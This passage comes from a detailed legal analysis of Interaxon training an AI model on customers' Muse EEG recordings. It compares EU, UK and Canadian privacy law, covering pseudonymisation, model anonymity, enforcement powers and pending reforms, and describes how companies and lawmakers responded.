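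A ruling from September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*, clarifies how the test works when two organisations hold the same data. Stalla-Bourdillon calls it a landmark judgment in *Between nuance and caution*. The case followed the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling the people who wrote them. Some of these people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, which found that the SRB should have informed them.

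The summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) gives three main findings:

- A person's opinions relate to that person, because they express the person's thinking.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. It may not be personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone.
- Whether an organisation must inform people depends on whether it could identify them when it collected the data. It doesn't matter whether a later recipient could.

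Data with the names removed may still be personal for the organisation that removed them, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. The Court of Justice of the European Union sent *EDPS v SRB* (2025) back to a lower court, according to its notice in the Official Journal. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm De Bandt notes that the findings also apply to the GDPR.

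Under the ruling, recordings without names remain personal data for Interaxon as long as the company can realistically connect them to accounts. The GDPR might not apply to an outside AI developer that received the same recordings without the key. A buyer that acquired both the accounts and the archive would have the same obligations as Interaxon.

The finding on notice helps customers most. Interaxon knew who its customers were when it collected the recordings, so removing their names later couldn't cancel its duty to inform them. The ruling concerned notice about who receives the data, not about AI training. But the Court based it on the relationship between the person and the organisation collecting the data, and the same reasoning fits notice about purposes.

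If Interaxon hadn't yet planned to train a model when it made a recording, it could argue that its original notice was complete. It would still have needed to give notice again before using the recording for a new purpose. Removing names first wouldn't have avoided that duty, because removing them to build a training set is itself a use of personal data.

### When a trained model is anonymous

The EDPB says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set or obtain such data by querying the model, even accidentally. A regulator should decide this case by case from the company's documentation, because a claim of anonymity alone isn't enough.

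Tai tried and failed to recover raw brainwaves from other EEG foundation models, which gives Interaxon some support. But the company would need evidence about its own model, including how it behaves under attack.

For the second condition, the Board expects regulators to check that no output relates to the people whose data trained the model. This is awkward for a company that trains on its own customers' data, and it is more sensible to read the condition as covering only information that comes from the training data. Read literally, it would mean the model isn't anonymous if Alice's old recordings were in the training set, because her next sleep report relates to her, even though that report comes from her new recording. The Board appears to take the narrower reading, because it treats personal data that a company collects while using an anonymous model as a separate matter.

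### What can happen to an unlawfully trained model

European regulators have clearer authority to order model deletion than regulators in Colorado or California. According to the EDPB, they can fine the company, restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. They can consider the seriousness of the infringement, the risks to people, the amount of data, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

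Interaxon could offer to retrain the model without its European customers' recordings. If it can no longer identify those recordings, an order against the whole dataset or model becomes more likely.

The effect on later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data:

| Model and user | Effect of unlawful training |
| --- | --- |
| Contains personal data, used by the company that trained it | An order about the training data restricts later use. The unlawful training also counts against a claim of legitimate interest. |
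| Contains personal data, used by another company | The new user should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. |
| Anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect it. |

A company could therefore train a model unlawfully, prove that it is anonymous, and keep using it. But the Board also says that regulators can impose corrective measures for the original training, including erasing the model. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a company cannot keep using a model that has been erased.

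The opinion also doesn't analyse two issues that are important to the Muse case: the rules on sensitive data and training without notice. Because it discusses training without a legal ground instead, a regulator that found only a notice violation would have less guidance on whether to order deletion. National law may add limits. The Board points to an Italian rule that nobody may use data processed in violation of data protection law.

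### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering changes that would make AI training easier. The European Commission proposed them in the Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament should have its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Its members have proposed more than a thousand amendments to the privacy provisions, which the campaign group noyb analysed in its *Ranking* (2026). Negotiations on a final text can't begin until Parliament has agreed its position, so none of these changes is law.

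White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The law firm Legance (2026) explains that the same dataset could be personal for one company but not for another. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the change went further than the Court's case law and would greatly reduce what the GDPR protects.

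The governments agreed with the regulators and kept the existing definition. An earlier working paper from the Council of the EU proposed moving the preamble's test for identifiability into the law itself and having the EDPB issue an opinion on pseudonymisation. The Commission's version would have done little for Interaxon, which can identify customers through their accounts, but it could have helped an outside developer that received recordings without names.

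Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that EU governments opposed a new article that would let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interest. By October they had accepted a version of it. noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) argues that this version would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking. The text mentions people's right to object, but noyb points out that they already have that right.

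noyb is right that this would shift the balance towards companies, though legitimate interest is already available for AI training. At present a company has to show that its interest outweighs those of its customers. Under noyb's reading of the new article, it could generally assume so. Customers would have to object, so the right would have the same weakness as California's right to limit if they didn't know about the training.

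If a Muse recording is health data, Interaxon would need a separate exception. The governments support an exception for sensitive data in AI development and have added safeguards to the Commission's proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Commission designed its version for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. A dataset made entirely of brain recordings wouldn't fit that description. The governments' text also defines scientific research and relaxes some duties for it, which might help Interaxon more.

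### Health and AI rules for headbands

The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, may give other organisations access to recordings from consumer headbands. From March 2029, companies that hold health data from wellness apps will generally have to make it available for approved secondary uses, including health research and the training of algorithms. Applicants will need a permit from a public body and will work with anonymised or pseudonymised data in a secure system. They can't use the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums.

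People can opt out, but their consent isn't required, so a university could train a model on Muse recordings under public supervision without asking the owners. The regulation doesn't authorise Interaxon to train its own model outside this system. If a Muse recording isn't health data, the regulation wouldn't give anyone access to it. A broad definition of health data would therefore protect the recordings more strictly under the GDPR but also open them to more researchers.

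Whether EU medical device rules apply depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, so a headband sold for sleep tracking or relaxation generally falls outside them. *Brain-sensing wearables surge into regulatory grey zone, new analysis warns*, from the Centre for Future Generations, covers 271 neurotechnology companies, of which 153 make consumer products and 118 focus on medicine. Nearly 65% of the consumer firms use EEG, partly because it lets them avoid the medical device rules. Interaxon would probably need medical device approval to sell a feature for detecting cognitive decline.

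The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data doesn't require that the data identify anyone, so EEG probably qualifies. The act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it treats such systems as high-risk and requires whoever uses them to inform the people affected. In June 2026, Parliament approved changes that kept the act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

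A headband that detects sleep stages or tiredness doesn't count as recognising emotions, because the act's preamble excludes physical states such as fatigue. A meditation score is harder to classify, because calm could be an emotion or a physical state. An employer in the EU couldn't use a Muse to find out whether staff were unhappy, but these rules wouldn't have stopped Interaxon from training on recordings the same people made at home.

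### Whether protecting individuals' data is enough

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, thinks that data protection leaves much of the problem unaddressed. Its statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, concerns what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures. These are the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. The group worries that such systems could infer hidden mental states and influence people through continuous feedback, and it compares their potential with that of large language models. It wants a coordinated policy across many areas of law.

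Interaxon has a small version of such an infrastructure. Recordings from its headbands train models, which improve features that help sell more headbands. Even if every customer in the training set consented, that consent would protect only those customers. If an employer used the model to monitor its workers' concentration, the GDPR would protect the workers' own recordings, but the AI Act's ban might not apply, because concentration isn't clearly an emotion. The workers would have had no say in how Interaxon built the model or whom it could sell it to.

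Others think existing law is broadly adequate. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* cites reports in which United Nations and European bodies see no evident need for new human rights to protect the mind. It also notes that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for such rights from its website. The question in these reports is narrower than the ethics group's, since a government could regulate neuro-AI infrastructures without creating a new human right.

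The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies* (2025) takes a position between these two. It calls for extra safeguards for neural data within privacy law and clear guidelines for consumer devices. One way to provide those safeguards would be to add neural data to the GDPR's list of sensitive data. Muse owners would then no longer have to prove that a meditation session reveals something about their health.

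Enforcing existing law would help the people whose recordings Interaxon used more than a new regulatory system would. The GDPR already required notice and a legal ground for using the recordings. Fifteen of the 57 companies Science reviewed had no privacy policy covering recordings from their devices. Any of the fifteen that sell to Europeans without giving notice some other way are breaking a rule that has applied since 2018. The ethics group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses remain unevenly developed, which is a reason to start with violations regulators can already prove. Its broader approach would matter more once companies begin selling brain foundation models to employers, insurers or advertisers, because those models could affect people who have never owned a headband.

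## The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it, but a Muse owner in Leeds still has nearly the same rights as one in Lyon. Interaxon had to tell her about training AI on her recordings and have a legal basis for doing so, and the UK regulator can impose large fines. An owner in Toronto, Interaxon's home city, has at least as strong a complaint about consent, but Canada's federal privacy commissioner can only recommend that a company change its practices.

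### How UK law classifies a brain recording

The UK GDPR applies to any company that offers its products to people in the UK, even if it has few customers there. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls neural data "neurodata". According to SCL's *ICO issues report warning of dangers of discrimination in neurotechnologies*, the ICO treats neurodata as personal information whenever it can be used to identify someone, whatever the company uses it for.

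Extra protection for a recording is less certain. The UK's list of special categories, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Processing of special categories of personal data*, includes genetic data, health data and biometric data used to identify someone, but not neural data. The ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* explains that a company using special category data needs one of ten exceptions, such as explicit consent.

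In a June 2023 report on neurotechnology, the ICO (2023) defined neurodata broadly, to include data from the nerves as well as the brain. It concluded that whether neurodata is special category data will often depend on why a company processes it, and is unlikely to depend on the particular technology. It also warned companies not to assume that neurodata is health data just because it comes from the body.

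On this view, neural data doesn't need its own category, because the law protects information based on what it reveals or how someone uses it. The same minute of EEG is health data when a clinic checks it for signs of epilepsy, but may be ordinary personal data when a game uses it to move a character.

That approach is hard to apply to a foundation model, because a company can train one before deciding what to use it for. Training Interaxon's model to fill in hidden pieces of a recording does not involve examining the wearer's health, but later adapting it to look for cognitive decline arguably would. The ICO could therefore classify the same recording differently at two stages of one project.

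A Muse owner may also find it harder in the UK than in the EU to argue that an ordinary sleep recording is health data. The EU ruling that treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data dates from 2024, and UK courts can consider EU judgments made after 2020 but don't have to follow them.

### The promised guidance and the citizens' jury

The 2023 report said the ICO would produce guidance specifically on neurotechnology "in the longer term". Three years later, the ICO still listed that guidance as in drafting. It planned to begin a public consultation in October 2026 and publish the final version in winter 2026–27. Guidance on AI foundation models was also in drafting, so companies training models on EEG were waiting for both. In the meantime, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026) advises companies to protect neurodata as if it were special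 category data.

The ICO commissioned a citizens' jury to prepare the guidance. Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* describes how twenty members of the public met online three times in March 2026, heard from specialists and discussed what they would accept. Most were comfortable with devices that help people sleep, provided the users control their own data. They opposed using brain data to monitor employees' focus, and most also opposed banning neurotechnology outright.

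The jurors found ordinary terms and conditions too dense for genuine consent and wanted simple opt-in choices. Lewis Silkin adds that they expected companies to explain secondary uses as well as the main one, and were surprised that brain data isn't automatically special category data. Many wanted a new legal category for it, because it captures subconscious activity that people can't fully control.

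Twenty jurors can't represent the public, and they gave their opinions after specialists had briefed them. Their views are still relevant to the legal test, because the ICO considers what customers would reasonably expect when a company claims a legitimate interest instead of asking for consent. The jurors' views are some evidence that people who accept a sleep headband don't necessarily expect the company to reuse their recordings.

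### Adding neural data to the protected list

UK ministers can now give neural data special category status without a new act of Parliament. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* became law on 19 June 2025, and this power took effect that August. Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) explains that ministers can add categories by regulation and later remove the ones they have added. According to Stevens & Bolton, they can also tailor the conditions for using a new category. The firm names neurodata as a possible new category.

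Ministers had not used the power for neural data when Lewis Silkin reviewed the subject in August 2026. If they did, Interaxon would need explicit consent or another exception before training on identifiable recordings, and couldn't rely on a legitimate interest alone.

The objection to a broad category is that it would restrict harmless uses just as much. A toy that moves when its owner concentrates would need explicit consent or another exception, even if it deleted the signal a second later. Ministers could address this through the tailored conditions, which makes a regulation more practical than only adding the category to the list. Lewis Silkin calls the power a potentially agile way to add protection while the technology enters the mainstream, but does not say whether it is the right one.

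### Commercial research and reuse

The 2025 Act also made it clearer that a company can use personal data for commercial research. According to the Act's explanatory notes, research, including technological development, can be publicly or privately funded and commercial or non-commercial, as long as someone could reasonably describe it as scientific. This part of the Act took effect on 5 February 2026, as RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* confirms.

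These changes came too late to excuse the training Interaxon announced in March 2025. They are also smaller than they seem, because the older UK GDPR had similar wording in its preamble and already treated research as compatible with the original purpose. They matter mainly for the unused part of the archive.

Suppose Interaxon wanted to train a new model on old recordings from British customers and called the work scientific research. Browne Jacobson explains that the Act waives the usual compatibility test for research. But Interaxon would still have several conditions to meet:

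- **A legal ground.** Compatibility with the original purpose doesn't supply one, so the company would still need consent or a legitimate interest. If it collected the recordings on the basis of consent, it would generally have to ask again.
- **Public interest.** If the recordings are health data and customers haven't given explicit consent, the research exception applies only to research in the public interest. A model for detecting dementia could meet that condition more easily than one for improving a meditation score.
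- **Safeguards.** The company must limit the data it uses, and the research must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. Outside approved medical research, it also can't use the exception to make decisions about the particular people in the dataset.
- **Notice.** A company can skip telling people about new research if telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Interaxon's customers have accounts with email addresses, so it would struggle to claim that.

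Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts commercial research but insists on safeguards, transparency and accountability. The ICO was still finishing its guidance on the new rules after a consultation closed on 5 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated guidance for research, archiving and statistical purposes* (2026).

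The Act also lets people consent to an area of scientific research when the exact purposes aren't yet known. This suits foundation models, whose uses often emerge after training. Interaxon could ask customers to consent to research on sleep and brain health without listing every future model. It would have to follow recognised ethical standards and, where possible, let customers consent to only part of the research. It couldn't treat silence, or acceptance of its old privacy policy, as consent.

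### Nameless recordings and UK enforcement

As in the EU, removing names doesn't end Interaxon's duties as long as the company can realistically connect the recordings to accounts. A 2026 Court of Appeal case on cyber security supports judging whether people are identifiable from the company's perspective. Bevan Brittan (2026) explains that the judges worried that, under a lower tribunal's approach, companies might not have had to protect data from an attacker who couldn't tell whose it was. By the same reasoning, Interaxon's archive needs protection even if a thief would see only recordings without names.

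The ICO is preparing more detailed advice. It consulted between 24 August and 19 October 2026 on draft guidance about anonymising research data, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to stop using or erase data. Customers can complain to the ICO or sue for compensation, including for distress. The ICO's power to make Interaxon destroy its model is less certain, because UK law doesn't mention models and a model that contains no personal data may fall outside the UK GDPR.

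The ICO is paying attention to AI training, at least by the largest companies. In October 2026 it secured data protection improvements from ten of the world's biggest foundation model developers, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). A company that makes EEG headbands is a much smaller target for the ICO, though its training data is more intimate than most web pages.

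### When a headband becomes a medical device in the UK

A headband is a medical device in the UK if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency doesn't usually count monitoring general wellbeing as a medical purpose. A Muse headband sold for relaxation or sleep tracking therefore isn't covered, but the same hardware would be if Interaxon sold it to diagnose insomnia. An app that screens for cognitive decline could also be a medical device, even if it uses an ordinary wellness headband. These rules come from the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

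Several members of the ICO's jury wanted medical-grade testing for any headset with explicit clinical claims, and UK medical device rules already broadly require this. Like the FDA's rules, they wouldn't have required Interaxon to ask users before training AI on their recordings. They also don't determine how privacy law classifies the data. The ICO points out that wellbeing products can overlap with health products, and a headband that isn't a medical device can still produce health data.

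### What Canadian law required Interaxon to ask

The main Canadian law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which covers companies' commercial use of personal information in Ontario and most other provinces. It applies to companies of any size. It also covers information about people who aren't Canadian, so a Muse owner abroad may be able to complain to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada about a Toronto company. The commissioner and the Australian regulator jointly investigated Ashley Madison, a Toronto dating site with users around the world.

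PIPEDA relies on consent more than the GDPR does. A company generally needs consent to collect, use or disclose personal information, and consent is valid only if customers could reasonably be expected to understand "the nature, purpose and consequences" of what they are agreeing to. A customer who accepted a policy that didn't mention AI training can't have understood that she was agreeing to it.

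Interaxon would also find it harder than under the GDPR to argue that training was compatible with the original purpose, because PIPEDA requires new consent for a new purpose unless a specific exception applies. The company would have to show that its original stated purposes already included training.

An exception for scholarly research lets a company use identifiable information without consent, but only if the research needs that information, the company keeps it confidential, getting consent is impracticable, and the company tells the commissioner before using it. Interaxon could have asked for consent through its app, so it probably could not show that getting consent was impracticable, even if it persuaded the commissioner that building its model was scholarly research.

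#### Sensitive information

PIPEDA has no fixed list of sensitive data. Medical records are almost always sensitive, but any information can be, depending on the context. This makes brain recordings easier to classify as sensitive than in the UK. A Muse owner can argue that her recordings are sensitive because of where the headband recorded her, how little control she had over what it captured, and what future software might extract from it, without first proving that EEG is health or biometric data.

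Under guidelines from the federal commissioner and two provincial ones, companies should generally get express consent when the information is sensitive, when the use falls outside customers' reasonable expectations, or when it creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. Training on sleep recordings falls outside those expectations and probably involves sensitive information, so Interaxon should have asked customers for express consent.

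#### Appropriate purposes

Even with consent, a company can use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. To decide this, the commissioner and the courts weigh how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a legitimate need, whether the use would meet that need, whether a less intrusive method exists, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit.

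The rule would probably allow a company to train a model for better sleep reports, especially with consent, since many people would consider this an appropriate use of recordings from volunteers. The rule matters more for how a company uses the finished model. If Interaxon used brain recordings to help insurers avoid customers with early signs of dementia, a regulator could object even if customers had ticked a consent box.

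#### De-identified recordings

PIPEDA covers "information about an identifiable individual" and has no separate test for de-identified data. Courts ask whether there is a serious possibility that someone could identify the person from the information, alone or combined with other available information. If Interaxon kept a key linking the recordings to accounts, PIPEDA almost certainly still covered the recordings.

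Without a key, whether the recordings are personal information would depend on how well someone could identify a person from the brainwaves alone. Nobody has shown that a headband's few sensors can pick one person out of Interaxon's customer base. The company could reasonably argue that a single anonymous night's recording isn't personal information, but its argument would be weaker for years of recordings from one person stored with her age and sex.

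### What the commissioner can do about it

The Privacy Commissioner can investigate Interaxon, publish findings and recommend changes, but can't order the company to make those changes or fine it for using data without consent. After the commissioner reports, the customer can apply to the Federal Court, which can order a company to correct its practices and award damages, including for humiliation. The commissioner can also go to court or negotiate a compliance agreement.

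No case has tested whether the Federal Court would order Interaxon to destroy a model. The court's power to correct practices seems broad enough to stop further training, and a judge might accept that continuing to use the model is part of the same practice. But a customer would have to wait for the commissioner's investigation to end, and would then need the time and money to argue a difficult point in court.

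### The 23andMe investigation

A case about genetic data shows how much this difference in powers matters. In October 2023 the American company 23andMe, which sells DNA tests directly to consumers, confirmed a data breach that affected almost seven million customers. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), the Canadian and UK commissioners jointly investigated whether the company had adequately protected its customers' information and properly notified the regulators and the people affected.

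The attackers had used credential stuffing, trying usernames and passwords stolen from other websites until some worked. About 320,000 of the affected customers were Canadian, according to Mondaq. The exposed data included health details, race, ethnicity and facts about relatives, some of it derived from customers' DNA. The commissioners found that 23andMe had failed to take basic steps to protect the data.

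The UK fined 23andMe £2.31 million, or about C$4.24 million. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had no legal power to fine the company, CP24 (2025) reported. He used the case to ask again for stronger powers, according to *Give me more power, privacy commissioner says after toothless 23andMe investigation* (Osman, 2025).

The case is a limited precedent for Muse because it was about security, not AI training, and because 23andMe held genetic data, which is on the UK's special category list. But it shows that both regulators will pursue a foreign company that sells consumers intimate tests to use at home, and that they can share the work. Interaxon is based in Canada, so it would be foreign only to the UK. The UK regulator could fine it, but the Canadian regulator couldn't.

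The 23andMe case also matters to customers whose headband maker might be sold. 23andMe went into bankruptcy during the investigation, and both regulators wrote to the trustee about the legal requirements for customers' data. Dufresne said that the company's obligations "should continue to apply to any new owner", according to IAPP. A buyer of Interaxon's archive could expect to be told the same, but Canada's commissioner would still need a court to enforce those obligations.

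### Quebec's stricter law

Muse owners in Quebec have a stronger regulator. The province rewrote its private-sector privacy act in 2021, and most of the changes took effect in September 2023. Companies must ask in clear terms for consent to each specific purpose, and they need express consent to use sensitive information for a new purpose. Information is sensitive if its medical, biometric or otherwise intimate nature gives people a high expectation of privacy. An EEG recording of someone asleep fits "intimate" well, even if nobody uses it to assess their health.

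But Quebec's law also has an exception that could suit Interaxon. A company can use information without consent if the use is necessary for study or research and the information is de-identified, which in Quebec means only that it no longer *directly* identifies the person. Removing names and email addresses may well be enough. Interaxon would also have to take reasonable measures against re-identification, and to persuade the regulator that training a commercial model is research and that this research requires customers' recordings.

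If the exception didn't apply, Interaxon would face more serious consequences than under federal law. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can make binding orders and impose penalties. Customers can also sue. If an unlawful infringement causes harm and is intentional or results from gross fault, the court must award at least C$1,000 in punitive damages.

### Bill C-36

On 15 June 2026, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Government of Canada, 2026). The two previous attempts to replace those rules, bills from 2020 and 2022, lapsed before becoming law, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026).

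The new law would still be based on consent, so a complaint about the Muse training would begin much as it does now. Enforcement would change more. Smart & Biggar reports that a new commission could issue binding orders, and that serious offences could bring fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue. Other violations would carry administrative penalties, which the table compares with those under existing laws.

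| Law | Binding orders from the regulator | Maximum administrative penalty (whichever is higher) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK GDPR | Yes | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| PIPEDA | No | None for using data without consent |
| Quebec's private-sector act | Yes | C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Bill C-36, if it passes | Yes | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue |

The bill would give these powers to a new body, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, rather than to the Privacy Commissioner, who has been asking for them. The new commission would also take over responsibility for private companies (Gowling WLG, 2026). It doesn't exist yet, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. A single regulator for privacy and online safety could investigate a company like Interaxon without dividing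 the work. However, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner reports to Parliament and has overseen PIPEDA since 2001, while the new body would have to build up its expertise and a reputation for independence.

The bill was still before Parliament on 19 September 2026, and Rijo (2026) wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the autumn session would decide its fate. The law professor Michael Geist estimates that even if the bill passes, it won't take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Until then, Interaxon could train on more of its archive without risking a federal fine for failing to get consent.

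## How companies, regulators and lawmakers responded

Interaxon revised its privacy policy after Science asked about the AI training, and is not known to have made any other changes in response. News searches on 6 December 2026 found no reaction to the article from the FTC or members of Congress, and no lawsuit over Muse recordings.

This doesn't mean that anyone has decided against investigating Interaxon. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, and the article had been out for only about a month. In a similar dispute over Meta's camera glasses, two US senators demanded answers about AI training seven months after journalists reported that contractors were viewing intimate footage.

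### What Interaxon conceded and changed

Tom's Hardware quotes Interaxon's marketing chief, Nadia Kumentas, as telling Science, "We agree users should be explicitly informed." Tech Times UK paraphrases this as an acknowledgement that customers should *have been* informed, which implies a past failure that Kumentas does not admit in the quotation.

Kumentas also spoke only about informing customers of AI training, not about asking for their consent.

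By 8 November, social media users were already mentioning that Interaxon had updated its policy. The old version didn't mention training AI on customers' data. According to Bradbury, Interaxon now states that it uses de-identified data to train machine learning models, while Tech Times UK reports only that it could use the data this way. Interaxon had already trained a model, but a customer who read the weaker wording might think training was only a possibility.

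Neither account mentions a way to opt out. The revised policy may still offer one, and it probably has a general section on deletion, because the GDPR and California's law require companies to tell customers about their right to it. Bradbury advises owners to check the policy and ask about opting out and deletion. It would also help to ask whether deletion covers de-identified copies, since a company could erase everything in a customer's account and keep such a copy in its training set.

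The revision came too late to affect the recordings Interaxon had already used. The press has not reported that the company has retrained the model, stopped using it or contacted the people whose recordings went into it. Even if Interaxon no longer knows who those people are, it could email every account holder to say that it trained a model on some customers' recordings.

Leong (9 November 2026) attributes progress on brain data mostly to regional pressure, such as the Colorado and California laws, rather than to openness by companies. Interaxon, however, made its revision because journalists asked it a direct question, which would be a slow way to fix the whole industry.

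### What other headset makers promise

Emotiv and Neurable, which also sell EEG headsets, have published their own terms for using brain data. The documents discussed here are older than the Science article, so they aren't replies to it.

Whether Emotiv's new opt-in rule for AI training helps customers much depends on how the company asks for consent. Under a 2025 version of its *Privacy Policy*, Emotiv recorded customers' consent to its terms of use at sign-up, and those terms included agreement to the privacy policy. If the new opt-in works the same way, customers must still accept everything together. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court found that kind of consent inadequate for research. It would be a much bigger change if Emotiv asked about AI training separately and let customers who said no still use the headset.

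Emotiv's 2025 policy also classed EEG as "non-identifiable information" and didn't treat demographic data as personal information. The expert panel that rated brain data partly supports the company's position on raw EEG, but the panel's warning about details such as age and postcode counts against its position on demographic data.

Neurable makes more specific promises. In an article about its business model, it says that it doesn't sell brain data and that it trains its models on "ethically-sourced, consented, de-identified neurodata", which it uses only to improve its product for users. On another page, it describes its consent as opt-in and time-limited, and offers customers a way to clear their data from its systems. It also appears to promise that people who refuse consent will keep the product's features.

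The company's privacy policy gives it more freedom. Neurable may share aggregated, de-identified or anonymised data with third parties for its lawful business purposes, including promoting the business. It asks for consent to a new use of *personal* information if the use is incompatible with the original purpose. These terms may not conflict with the promises in practice, since the sharing clause may be meant for ordinary usage statistics, not EEG. But a customer who relied on the article would expect tighter limits on de-identified brain data than the sharing clause alone provides.

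Neurable's openness also exposes it to a legal risk that Interaxon avoided by staying silent. If Neurable ever used brain data in a way it had publicly ruled out, which nobody has reported, it would be an easier target than Interaxon for an FTC deception case. A law that mainly punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer promises, unless it also requires them to disclose how they use the data.

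### The case for large EEG datasets

The best defence of training on customers' recordings is that it could help people. 許 mentions seizure detection as a possible benefit, and Piramidal's work with hospital recordings suggests this is realistic.

Before the investigation, Interaxon made a broader argument in an undated Muse article about Hubert Banville, one of its researchers. The company wrote that much of the world's EEG data sits unlabelled and largely unused in laboratories because people can't review it all by hand. Computers would have to do that work, it said, before EEG could become widely available for sleep tracking, meditation and other uses that aren't medical emergencies. This is a good reason to train models on unlabelled recordings, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't ask the people it recorded for permission.

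In June 2025, Muse also cited more than 200 studies led by outside researchers, at institutions including the Mayo Clinic, MIT and Harvard. These studies suggest that scientists find the headband useful, but they don't show that scientists need recordings from Interaxon's customers. A university study using a Muse would normally recruit its own participants and ask for their consent.

A scientific argument against relying on consent is that a model trained only on volunteers could work less well for everyone else, because people who agree to training may differ in age or health from people who refuse. But training on all customers wouldn't produce a representative sample either, because people who buy a meditation headband are already an unusual group. Interaxon could also correct for some of the difference by comparing the ages of those who agreed and those who refused.

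Some neuroscientists worry that lawmakers will respond to commercial misuse with rules that also obstruct research. *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Transmitter, argues that laws based on use would protect basic research. Most American neural data laws instead define protected data by its source, the nervous system. A use-based law could let a university study epilepsy with Muse recordings while stopping an insurer from using them to set premiums. But it would face the same difficulty with foundation models as the UK regulator's purpose-based approach.

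Bradbury calls research into seizure detection laudable, but only if the company first tells people that it will use their recordings. Interaxon could easily have told its customers through the app they already use to read their sleep reports.

### Regulators and legislators after publication

The searches on 6 December covered the FTC, Congress and lawsuits. They didn't cover state bills, trade bodies, the authorities in Colorado and California, or regulators in Canada, the UK, the EU and Chile, so they may have missed some responses.

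Even a complaint made on the day of publication might not have produced a public result by then. Canada's privacy commissioner normally has a year to report on a complaint. Under the GDPR, a regulator has three months to update the complainant on its progress. Chile's constitutional procedure is faster.

Legislators also had little opportunity to act. California's new legislative session begins on 7 December, and Colorado's begins in January. A bill introduced in the US Congress in November would have faced the same January deadline as the MIND Act.

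California's legislators will return to an argument over brain data rules that began before the Science article. In August, *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) described companies, lawmakers and unions as competing to shape those rules. Supporters of stricter rules can cite the Muse case as an example of in-house training, which the 2026 bills didn't address.

Senator Ed Markey is an obvious person to take up the case in Congress, since he co-signed the 2025 letter to the FTC about brain data and is a sponsor of the MIND Act. In October 2026 he was also pressing Meta about training AI on data from a different kind of wearable.

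### The inquiry into Meta's glasses

Markey and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's AI glasses, which have a built-in camera. Markey's office announced the letter on 29 October, according to Targeted News Service. That was before Science published its article, so the letter wasn't a reaction to the Muse findings.

The senators were responding to several reports of privacy violations. In March, Swedish journalists reported that workers in Kenya were labelling uncensored footage from the glasses, including sexual content, to help train AI. Meta ended its contract with those workers less than two months later, according to *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026). Other reports described men using the glasses to film women secretly.

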